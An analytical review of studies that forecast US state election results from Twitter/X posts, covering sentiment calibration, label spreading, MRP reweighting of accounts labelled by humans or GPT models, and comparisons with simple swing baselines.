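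The Monkey Cage's *using these 4 steps pollsters could use social media data* (2016) describes another national calibration, in which researchers fitted sentiment scores to RealClearPolitics' national polls each day from September 19 to October 2. These national figures contain no information about how the relation between tweets and opinion varies by state.

Other findings are less encouraging about short-term change, the most important part of Beauchamp's claim. Pasek et al. (2020), in *Who's Tweeting About the President*, found that tweet sentiment and presidential approval followed similar trends over the long run but very different ones over shorter periods, even after adjusting for demographics. They measured sentiment rather than fitting words to polls, so this doesn't refute Beauchamp. *Analyzing and Estimating Support for U.S. Presidential Candidates in Twitter Polls* (2024) counts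 his study among several with limited accuracy, arguably because unambiguous signs of support are hard to find in ordinary language.

### Spreading labels from safe states

Gong, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring relative opinion from location-based social media*, used a handful of states with predictable votes in place of polls. They collected 2.2 million tweets about Clinton and Trump from September 1 to election day 2016, and used political hashtags to label 238,142 of them by the candidate supported or opposed. A neural network then represented each word as a list of 50 numbers, so that words used by the same camp were close together. They averaged these numbers to get a position for each user, and then for each state.

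To turn the states' positions into calls, they labeled four places as safe Democratic (California, Massachusetts, New York and the District of Columbia) and four states as safe Republican (Nebraska, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wyoming). Every other state repeatedly took a weighted mix of the labels of the 18 states nearest to it in position, until the labels stopped changing.

The method missed only Wisconsin and Kansas. Excluding the eight places whose answers it was given, it called 41 of 43 correctly, compared with 37 for the no-change baseline. The Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large academic survey from the same weeks, missed seven states. The method has the best nationwide result of any here that uses tweets without polls.

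This result comes from one election, analyzed afterward, and it depended on the choice of starting states. With eight starting labels drawn at random, half for each party, the median number of errors was between four and six for the better neighborhood sizes, though Gong and colleagues report that other sets of safe states gave results similar to theirs. A version with 12 starting labels made one error or none, but the four extra labels included Wisconsin and Kansas, the two states the method had previously got wrong. They suggest that accurate polls could supply such labels in advance, but the survey they used for comparison also got Wisconsin wrong.

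Regional language could also be improving the fit. If Southern states are close together on the map partly because Southerners write alike, the map reflects where people live as well as their opinions. Separating the two would require data from a second election in which some states' support had shifted.

### Georgia's counties

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Forecast Presidential Election Using Twitter Data?*, fitted their model to votes instead of polls, which keeps polling errors out of the model. They adapted older forecasting models, which predict the vote from economic growth and poll support, by replacing the polls with Twitter sentiment. They used 57,912 geotagged tweets from Georgia between the first debate of 2016 and election day.

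Liu and colleagues assigned each of 8,346 users to the county where the user tweeted most often between 8 p.m. and 8 a.m. Wilkinson, a rural county, had more than 2,000 tweets because Twitter placed tweets tagged only "Georgia" at the state's central point. The researchers removed these tweets. They then compared each user's average tone toward the two candidates on a scale from 0 to 4. A user whose tone favored Clinton by 0.4 or more counted as a full supporter, and one whose tone favored her by 0.2 counted as three-quarters of a supporter. The tone scores matched hand labels for 57 of 100 tweets.

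Liu and colleagues chose a decision tree, which called 81 percent of counties correctly in cross-validation, where each tenth of the counties is tested using a tree fitted to the other nine-tenths. But Trump won 99 of the 122 counties in the data, so calling every county for Trump also scores 81 percent. Three of the other models they tried seem to have done that, since their scores are the same. When they refitted the tree on all the counties, it got 118 of 122 right, but they stress that this is "not a real prediction". The best model for vote shares missed by about 15 points.

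The analysis excluded another 37 of Georgia's 159 counties because the data had no Twitter users there. The economic figures were growth rates for 2015 to 2016, which were not fully available on election day. A model fitted to a single election also can't estimate how changes in the economy move the vote from one election to the next, which was the purpose of the older national models. Liu and colleagues proposed testing their Georgia model on the 2020 election, but no such test seems to have been published.

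### Adding tweets to polls and census figures

*A Hybrid Method of Sentiment Analysis and Machine Learning Algorithm*, by Feng, Chen and colleagues, did use a later election. They fitted their models to state results from 2012 and 2016 and tested them on 2020, with polling averages, census and economic figures, and the tone of located tweets as inputs. The 96 percent accuracy they report, or 49 right calls of 51, depends on a change to the calling rule. Normally a model calls a state for the party it considers more likely to win. Feng and colleagues required a 90 percent probability before calling a state Republican. Their accuracy figures for each party imply these totals:

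| Model | Right calls, 50% rule | Right calls, 90% rule |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 45 | 49 |
| Neural network | 46 | 49 |

The no-change baseline gets 46, so neither model beat it under the ordinary rule. Feng and colleagues explain the new rule as a way to handle states such as Arizona and Georgia, which voted Republican in 2012 and 2016 and then switched, but nobody knew they had switched until the votes were in. Giving doubtful states to the Democrat works for 2020 but would have hurt accuracy in 2024, when Trump won all seven swing states.

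The tweets' own contribution is unclear. Leaving them out raised the neural network's errors from two to seven, but the boosted trees scored 49 with or without them. In a decision tree, the two polling averages had a combined importance of 0.40, compared with 0.09 for the two tweet scores among the top ten inputs. Feng and colleagues also observe that each state's share of positive tweets about the Republicans followed a consistent pattern in all three elections. This may be the Massachusetts problem again, since a number that hardly changes can identify the state without showing how opinion has moved.

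A hybrid model is more convincing if its forecasts are published before the vote. George Washington University's *GW Launches Presidential Prediction Project for 2020 Battleground States* (2020) promised new projections from the PEORIA Project's model every two weeks until the election.

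## Treating accounts as survey respondents and reweighting them

A researcher can also treat each account as a survey respondent. A human reader or a language model infers the owner's state, sex, age, education, past vote and current choice from the profile and recent tweets. The researcher then gives more weight to groups that are underrepresented on X and less to those that are overrepresented, as pollsters do with their respondents.

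Forecasts of this kind have correctly predicted 50 or 51 contests, far more than the tallies did. They also rely heavily on the results of earlier elections.

### How X's users differ from voters

About 22 percent of Americans were on X when Cerina designed his 2024 polls, and people with high incomes and college degrees were heavily over-represented among them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,022 adults and found fewer American users than in 2021, according to Axios' *Social media users flee X, flock to TikTok and Reddit* (2025). Törnberg (2026), in *Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024*, compared two rounds of a large academic election survey and found that visiting and posting on the platform had fallen by nearly half, mainly because Democrats took part less.

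The partisan lean of Twitter's users has reversed. In 2023 more than a quarter of Democrats used the platform, compared with a fifth of Republicans, according to Techyes' *Pew social media landscape 2025*. In an evenly divided electorate, those rates would make about 56 percent of users Democrats. By 2025 Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it, according to Pew surveys cited in Baltimore Fishbowl's *Some social media platforms become more polarized reflecting a hyper partisan America*. A fixed correction that worked on tweets from 2020 would therefore push an estimate in the wrong direction today.

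X's users are also unusually exposed to politics. Pew Research Center found that 74 percent see at least some political content there and 59 percent use it partly to keep up with politics. Among those who post about politics, 54 percent of Republicans but only 33 percent of Democrats said a major reason was that they feel their views are welcome. If Democrats who feel unwelcome stop posting, they drop out of a sample of tweets even though they still have accounts and vote.

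People who tweet about candidates can favor one side much more strongly than users in general. In *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, Cerina and Duch (2023) had human readers label accounts that had tweeted about Biden or Trump during the 2020 campaign. In the part of the sample that a language model also labeled, the readers assigned 2,197 accounts to Biden and 969 to Trump. Biden's share of the two-candidate total was 69 percent, compared with 52 percent in the actual vote.

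### Weighting two groups

Post-stratification corrects a sample whose groups are the wrong size. Take an invented state with 1,000 labeled accounts:

| Group | Share of the state's voters | Accounts | Support for the Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| College graduates | 40% | 700 | 60% |
| Everyone else | 60% | 300 | 42% |

The raw estimate is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 42 = 54.6 percent. Weighting each group by its share of the voters gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 42 = 49.2 percent, which changes the predicted winner.

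The correction costs some precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on only 300 accounts. The standard error rises from 1.6 points to 1.9.

Reweighting also requires the researcher to know who belongs to each group. Pollsters ask people about their education, but a researcher using tweets has to guess. If the researcher mistakes a third of the non-graduates for graduates, the apparent graduates number 800 and support the Democrat at 57.75 percent. The weighted estimate then falls to 48.3, almost a point too low, even if the researcher has identified every account's candidate correctly.

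### From two groups to thousands

Two groups are too few. Voters differ by age, sex, race, income and past vote as well, and a state forecast needs every combination of these in every state. Most combinations will have no accounts at all. Multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP), which Langer Research applied to poll interviews in 2016, fills the gaps in five steps:

1. Build a table of every kind of voter in every state, with the number of people of each kind. The table that Cerina and Duch used in 2023 had 117,844 rows. One of them, for Asian women in Wyoming over 65 with a degree, a middling income and no vote in 2016, contained an estimated 0.06 of a person.
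2. Label each account with the same traits and with a candidate.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the candidate from the traits and the state. In simplified form,

   log-odds of support = national level + state effect + age effect + education effect + … + *b* × state's past vote

4. Use the fitted model to predict support in every row, including the empty ones.
5. Multiply each row's predicted support by its number of people, add up the rows for each state, and divide by the state's total.

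"Multilevel" refers to how the model estimates the state effects in step 3. A state with few accounts gets an estimate close to what the model would expect from its residents' traits and its past vote. One with many accounts gets an estimate closer to what those accounts favor. Roughly, the weight on a state's own accounts is

weight = *n* × *d*² / (*n* × *d*² + 50²)

where *n* is the number of accounts and *d* is the typical distance, in points, between a state's true support and the model's expectation for it. If *d* is 5, a state with 500 accounts gets a weight of 83 percent on its own data, and a state with 20 accounts gets 17 percent.

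This borrowing keeps six enthusiastic users in Wyoming from determining the state's estimate. But it also pulls unusual states toward the average, an effect called *shrinkage*. If a state with 20 accounts is actually 6 points more Democratic than the model expects, its estimate will on average be only 1 point more Democratic than expected. Placing accounts in the wrong state also makes states look more alike, but shrinkage happens even when every account is placed correctly.

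Adding past votes to a model can reduce shrinkage, because Wyoming's estimate then depends partly on how the state voted last time and is not pulled as far toward the average state. Most people vote for the same party each time, so the more a model relies on past votes, the more its estimates resemble the last election's results.

### Differences within groups

Weighting by traits cannot correct for differences between people who share those traits. Suppose that 42 percent of the non-graduates who tweet in the invented state support the Democrat, but only 38 percent of all its non-graduates do. Her true support is then 46.8 percent, but the weighted estimate is still 49.2 percent and would stay there even with a million accounts. Weighting requires that, within each group, whether someone is in the sample be unrelated to how they vote, a condition statisticians call *ignorability*.

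Tweets about candidates are unlikely to meet this condition. Cerina and Duch therefore adapted a correction that King and Zeng devised for studies of rare events. It compares the sample's overall support for a candidate with the support in national polls. If 69 percent of the accounts favor the Democrat and the polls put her at 54, the sample inflates her odds by a factor of

(0.69 / 0.54) / (0.31 / 0.46) ≈ 1.9

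The correction divides her odds in every state by 1.9. In a state where 65 percent of the accounts favor her, her odds fall from 1.86 to 0.98, which corresponds to 49.5 percent support.

Cerina and Duch tested this on 150 simulated populations in which supporters of some options were less likely to enter the sample. The average bias in the weighted estimates was 9.3 points higher than with random sampling, and the correction reduced that difference to 1.5 points.

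This large gain comes from outside the sample, because the method takes the national level of support from polls and uses the tweets only to estimate how the states differ. The correction is also the same in every state, so if Republicans in Michigan were especially likely to have left X, the estimate for Michigan would still be wrong.

### One national mood and the map of 2008

Choy and colleagues' 2012 forecast shows how much a forecast can depend on past votes. They collected 7.5 million English tweets naming Barack Obama or Mitt Romney between August 12 and October 31, and scored their tone with AFINN, a general-purpose word list. They did not sort the tweets by state, so they had a single national sentiment figure, which they combined with each state's earlier vote in two ways. One model applied that figure to everyone in a state who used the internet, and the other only to the share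 of the population on Twitter.

The second model named the winner in all 51 contests. Its state estimates can be reproduced almost exactly from the official results of 2008:

estimate = 0.9 × Obama's share in 2008 + 0.1 × 50.4

This gives 88.25 percent for the District of Columbia, where Obama had 92.46 percent, and 35.96 percent for Oklahoma, where he had 34.35 percent. Both results match the published figures to two decimal places. So the model gave the old election result a weight of 90 percent and the Twitter figure a weight of 10 percent, and it used the same Twitter figure for every state.

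The model correctly called Indiana and North Carolina, the two states that changed party. It appears to have used Obama's 2008 share of all votes, including those for minor candidates, and given Romney everything left over. Obama won Indiana in 2008 with 49.95 percent to John McCain's 48.91, so this method started him below half in a state he had won, and the model estimated his share there at 49.99 percent. In North Carolina, which he had won with 49.70 percent, it estimated 49.90. With Obama's share of the two-party vote, the same formula would have given him both states, for 49 correct calls, the same as repeating the 2008 map.

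The tweets had almost no effect on the predicted winners. Each percentage point of sentiment changed a state's estimate by a tenth of a point, so any sentiment figure from about 41 to 50.4 percent would have produced the same 51 predictions.

The draft posted by Choy and colleagues already contains both sets of state estimates and cites web pages retrieved on November 5, the day before the election. The first model made 48 correct calls but wrongly gave Obama Indiana, Missouri and North Carolina. The second model was slightly more accurate than the unchanged 2008 shares, but that isn't evidence that the tweets helped either, because moving the 2008 shares toward 50 percent without using tweets would have done about as well.

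### Paid readers in 2020

*Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel via Human Intelligence* (Cerina and Duch, 2020), published on the day of the 2020 election, contains a forecast that used information about individual people. Cerina and Duch had collected about 3.5 million tweets naming Biden or Trump since August 1. About 35,000 users had tweeted at least ten times, and the researchers drew 500 to 1,000 of these users each day for labeling.

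The readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker earned $1.25 for describing one Twitter user and then answering the same questions about themselves. The task produced labels for 5,350 Twitter users and answers from about 2,500 workers. The forecast used both, so it is partly an ordinary online survey, although of an unusual group of people.

Cerina and Duch used a random forest instead of a multilevel regression. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case 1,000. They applied its predictions to a table of likely voters built from registration files. They also gave the model dozens of facts about each state, including how it voted in 2012 and 2016.

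The weighted estimates were still too favorable to Biden. Cerina and Duch shifted every state 4 points toward Trump, the average gap between their estimates and FiveThirtyEight's election-day forecast. They then judged their results by how close they came to that same forecast. The average difference was 3.9 points across all states and 3.0 in the competitive ones, with Wisconsin a large outlier. Because the shift had already removed the average gap, these differences reflect disagreement about individual states, and 3 points is a large difference in states that a candidate can win by one point.

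The map predicted 339 electoral votes for Biden, who won 306. It used FiveThirtyEight's predictions for the District of Columbia and for one district each in Maine and Nebraska. Trump won the Maine district.

### The same election with a language model

For their 2023 paper, Cerina and Duch labeled these same accounts with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, which cost less than a cent per account, compared with about $1.50 for a human label. They fitted MRP with the King and Zeng correction, again taking the national level from FiveThirtyEight. Because they also fitted the same model to other samples, their paper offers the most informative comparison of its kind.

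| Source | Accounts or people | Bias in the margin | Margin error (RMSE) | Results inside 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, GPT-3.5, at least 10 tweets each | 4,453 | 5 toward Biden | 6 | 65% |
| Twitter, GPT-3.5, at least 5 tweets each | 29,276 | 9 toward Biden | 10 | 14% |
| Twitter, human readers | 4,293 | 9 toward Biden | 11 | 47% |
| The workers' own answers | 2,492 | 0 | 9 | 84% |
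| Academic election survey | 8,280 | 0 | 3 | 100% |
| FiveThirtyEight | – | 4 toward Biden | 5 | 88% |
| Uniform swing | – | 1 toward Trump | 3 | – |

The academic survey shows that the model works well with a good sample. With tweets, even the best version had twice the error and was less accurate than a uniform swing based on the true national result. The largest Twitter sample had the worst intervals because adding accounts narrowed the range around an estimate that was off by 9 points.

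FiveThirtyEight's forecast also favored Biden, so using its national level could explain part of the bias. It can't explain all of it, because the workers' own answers went through the same correction and showed no bias.

Cerina and Duch also checked how well the estimates captured each state's change since the 2016 election. The best Twitter version explained 22 percent of the variation between states in the Democrats' change and 45 percent in the Republicans'. Those figures are respectable, but the model also used each state's region, racial makeup, education levels and Covid deaths, along with the state of the national economy. These may account for some of the explained variation, and a version without the tweets would have shown how much.

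GPT-3.5's advantage over the human readers is also suspect because its training data ran to September 2021, ten months after the vote. Cerina and Duch acknowledge that it may have labeled accounts in a way that fitted the known result.

When the readers and GPT-3.5 both assigned an account to Biden or Trump, they chose the same candidate 97 percent of the time. They agreed far less on turnout. At least one of them marked 649 accounts as people who would stay home, but both marked only 71 of these. Their agreement on household income was no better than chance, and because income was one of the traits used for weighting, some of the weights were based on guesses.

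### PoSSUM in 2024

Cerina ran his PoSSUM polls with a version of GPT-4o whose training data ended in October 2023, so the data could not include the election result. He published five polls on GitHub and X between August and October 2024. The last ran from October 17 to 26, covered about 1,050 accounts, and put the probability of a Trump win at 65 percent.

The program screened out organizations, foreigners and accounts without a location, then filled quotas. Cerina set the quotas by listing the people a random sample would contain, such as three white women aged 25 to 34 with household incomes of $25,000 to $50,000 who had voted for Biden. GPT-4o guessed each user's traits from the profile. If the quota for that kind of person was full, the program dropped the account. Otherwise it downloaded the user's last 20 tweets, or 40 for users found through nonpolitical topics, and GPT-4o filled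 in the whole questionnaire.

Small changes in wording can change a language model's answer, so Cerina asked about the vote in four ways:

- with the same list of candidates for every user
- with only the candidates on the ballot in the user's state
- with that list and the state's 2020 results
- together with the questions about age, income and other traits

The most common of the four answers became the user's vote, with ties broken at random. MRP then turned the votes into state estimates, using a population table that included how people had voted in 2020.

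The final poll correctly predicted the winner in every state except Nevada. Its margins had a root-mean-square error of 7.3 points overall and about 3 points in the seven swing states. Its 90 percent intervals contained only 61 percent of the results. The poll ranked the states by margin very well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but it ranked the swing states poorly, with a negative correlation.

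Shrinkage explains how a poll can miss by 7 points on average and still call almost every winner correctly. Suppose a model shrinks every margin by a fifth. Trump's 46-point lead in Wyoming becomes 37 points, and his 0.9-point lead in Wisconsin becomes 0.7. The Wyoming error is large, but the predicted winner is right in both states. To counteract shrinkage, Cerina added a term that let the effect of a person's past vote vary with the state's past result, but this was not enough. The 1,050 accounts provided only about 20 per contest, too few to move most states' estimates away from what the model would predict without them.

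The Nevada miss has a more specific cause. PoSSUM found that Hispanic voters had shifted 1.1 points toward Trump since 2020, while polls from the same weeks showed an average shift of 18.9 points. Cerina suspects that GPT-4o relied on stereotypes and labeled many right-leaning Hispanic users as white. If so, the error distorted the weighting in two ways, by making the Hispanic group look too Democratic and by adding Hispanic Republicans to the white group. Among Black voters, PoSSUM found a shift of 8.7 points, close to the polls' 8.4.

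PoSSUM also overestimated minor candidates. On average across the states, a model fitted to all five polls overstated support for Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and for Cornel West by 3 points. Kennedy had endorsed Trump in August but stayed on the ballot in many states. GPT-4o's training data predated the endorsement and the prompts did not mention it, so GPT-4o may have treated him as a serious contender.

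### PoSSUM and the pollsters

Cerina compared the final poll with 464 state polls from 137 pollsters. Each comparison covers only the states that the pollster surveyed.

| Pollster | PoSSUM's margin error (RMSE) relative to the pollster's |
|---|---|
| CNN/SSRS | 3.3 points lower |
| Washington Post/George Mason | 1.8 lower |
| YouGov | 1.1 lower |
| Marist | 0.5 lower |
| New York Times/Siena | 0.5 lower |
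| Morning Consult | 0.6 higher |
| Trafalgar | 0.7 higher |
| Emerson | 1.4 higher |
| Fabrizio/McLaughlin | 1.4 higher |
| ActiVote | 2.1 higher |
| AtlasIntel | 2.2 higher |

Overall, PoSSUM did about as well as the average pollster, which is impressive for one person with a language model and a basic subscription to X's data. Cerina argues that the comparison favors the pollsters because they can choose states they know well.

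There are two reasons to discount the result, however. Cerina kept each pollster's latest poll in a state if it began after July 25, so some polls may have been months older than PoSSUM's. More importantly, a state poll of 800 people has several points of sampling error in its margin, while PoSSUM's estimates relied on the 2020 results, which have none. Any method that starts from the last election's results and adjusts them slightly will be more accurate than many well-conducted polls in a year when state results change little.

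### What the tweets added

PoSSUM's final poll put the national shift toward Trump since 2020 at 2.5 points. (It was 5.9.) Applying a uniform swing of 2.5 points to the official 2020 results, and ignoring everything else in the poll, gives these Trump leads in the swing states:

| State | 2020 result | Moved by 2.5 points | 2024 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | −0.3 | +2.2 | +5.5 |
| Georgia | −0.2 | +2.3 | +2.2 |
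| Michigan | −2.8 | −0.3 | +1.4 |
| Nevada | −2.4 | +0.1 | +3.1 |
| North Carolina | +1.3 | +3.8 | +3.2 |
| Pennsylvania | −1.2 | +1.3 | +1.7 |
| Wisconsin | −0.6 | +1.9 | +0.9 |

Only Michigan is wrong, and no state outside this group changes hands. The rule therefore gets 50 of 51, the same as PoSSUM. Its margins are better:

| Forecast | Right calls of 51 | Margin error (RMSE), all states | Margin error (RMSE), swing states |
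|---|---|---|---|
| PoSSUM | 50 | 7.3 | about 3 |
| 2020 margins moved by 2.5 points | 50 | about 3 | 1.9 |
| 2020 margins unchanged | 45 | about 5 | 3.8 |

Across the whole country, PoSSUM's margins were less accurate than the unchanged 2020 results. In the swing states, they were more accurate than the 2020 results but less accurate than the simple shift. The 2020 results also matched the 2024 order of the swing states better than PoSSUM did, with a rank correlation of 0.5. On this evidence, the state-level part of the poll made the forecast worse.

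The national estimate may still have been useful. YouGov's national polls from the same period showed a shift of 1.9 points, and moving the 2020 margins by that much gives 49 correct calls, missing Michigan and Nevada. PoSSUM's national figure was therefore slightly better than a leading pollster's, but it is one figure from one election, and a gap of 0.6 points is well within chance error for a sample of 1,050.

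PoSSUM used the 2020 vote in its quotas, one of its four prompts, its regression and its population table. All of these uses would tend to keep the national estimate near the 2020 result, so the movement away from it must come from the accounts or from GPT-4o's prior assumptions about the voters.

Cerina's data suggest that the second source was large. He asked the model to rate how speculative each of its answers was, from 0 to 100. Of the 4,982 users in the five polls, 2,814 had a score above 80 on at least one trait needed for the vote model, meaning that their profile and tweets gave almost no information about that trait. Dropping these users made the forecast much worse, partly because it left only 377 accounts in the final poll. Cerina concludes that the guesses contained useful knowledge about what such people are like. That may well be right, but this knowledge came from the model's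 training and would have been available without buying any tweets from X.

### Tests without the tweets

Cerina says that a language model given only demographic descriptions might have done as well, and the published results can't settle whether it would have. The closest existing evidence comes from *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026), in which language models predicted almost daily during the 2024 campaign what share of voters would view each candidate favorably. All nine configurations that gave usable answers about Kamala Harris overestimated her favorability, by 10 to 40 points. GPT-4o put it above 80 percent when polls had her close to even. Giving the models internet access did not reliably help.

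PoSSUM also used a version of GPT-4o, and its national margin was only 3.3 points too favorable to Harris. Something in the protocol evidently limited the model's optimistic bias. The tweets may have done so, but the quotas and weights based on the 2020 vote would have had the same effect. Parikh and colleagues also studied national favorability rather than how each state would vote.

A direct test would be to run the whole protocol twice on the same accounts. In the second run, each user would keep their state, traits and past vote but be given the tweets of another user who matched them on all three. If the state estimates were equally accurate, the tweets would have added nothing about the states beyond what the traits and past votes supplied. Collecting 20 to 40 tweets from each of 1,050 accounts would cost roughly $150 at X's 2026 prices, before the cost of screening.

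The 2024 election can no longer be used for such a test, because newer models have the results in their training data. Rerunning the original polls is also difficult, because OpenAI has changed GPT-4o in undocumented ways. Even during the campaign, Cerina had to keep using the May version because later ones too often refused to infer traits from social media profiles. X also bans inferring individual users' politics.
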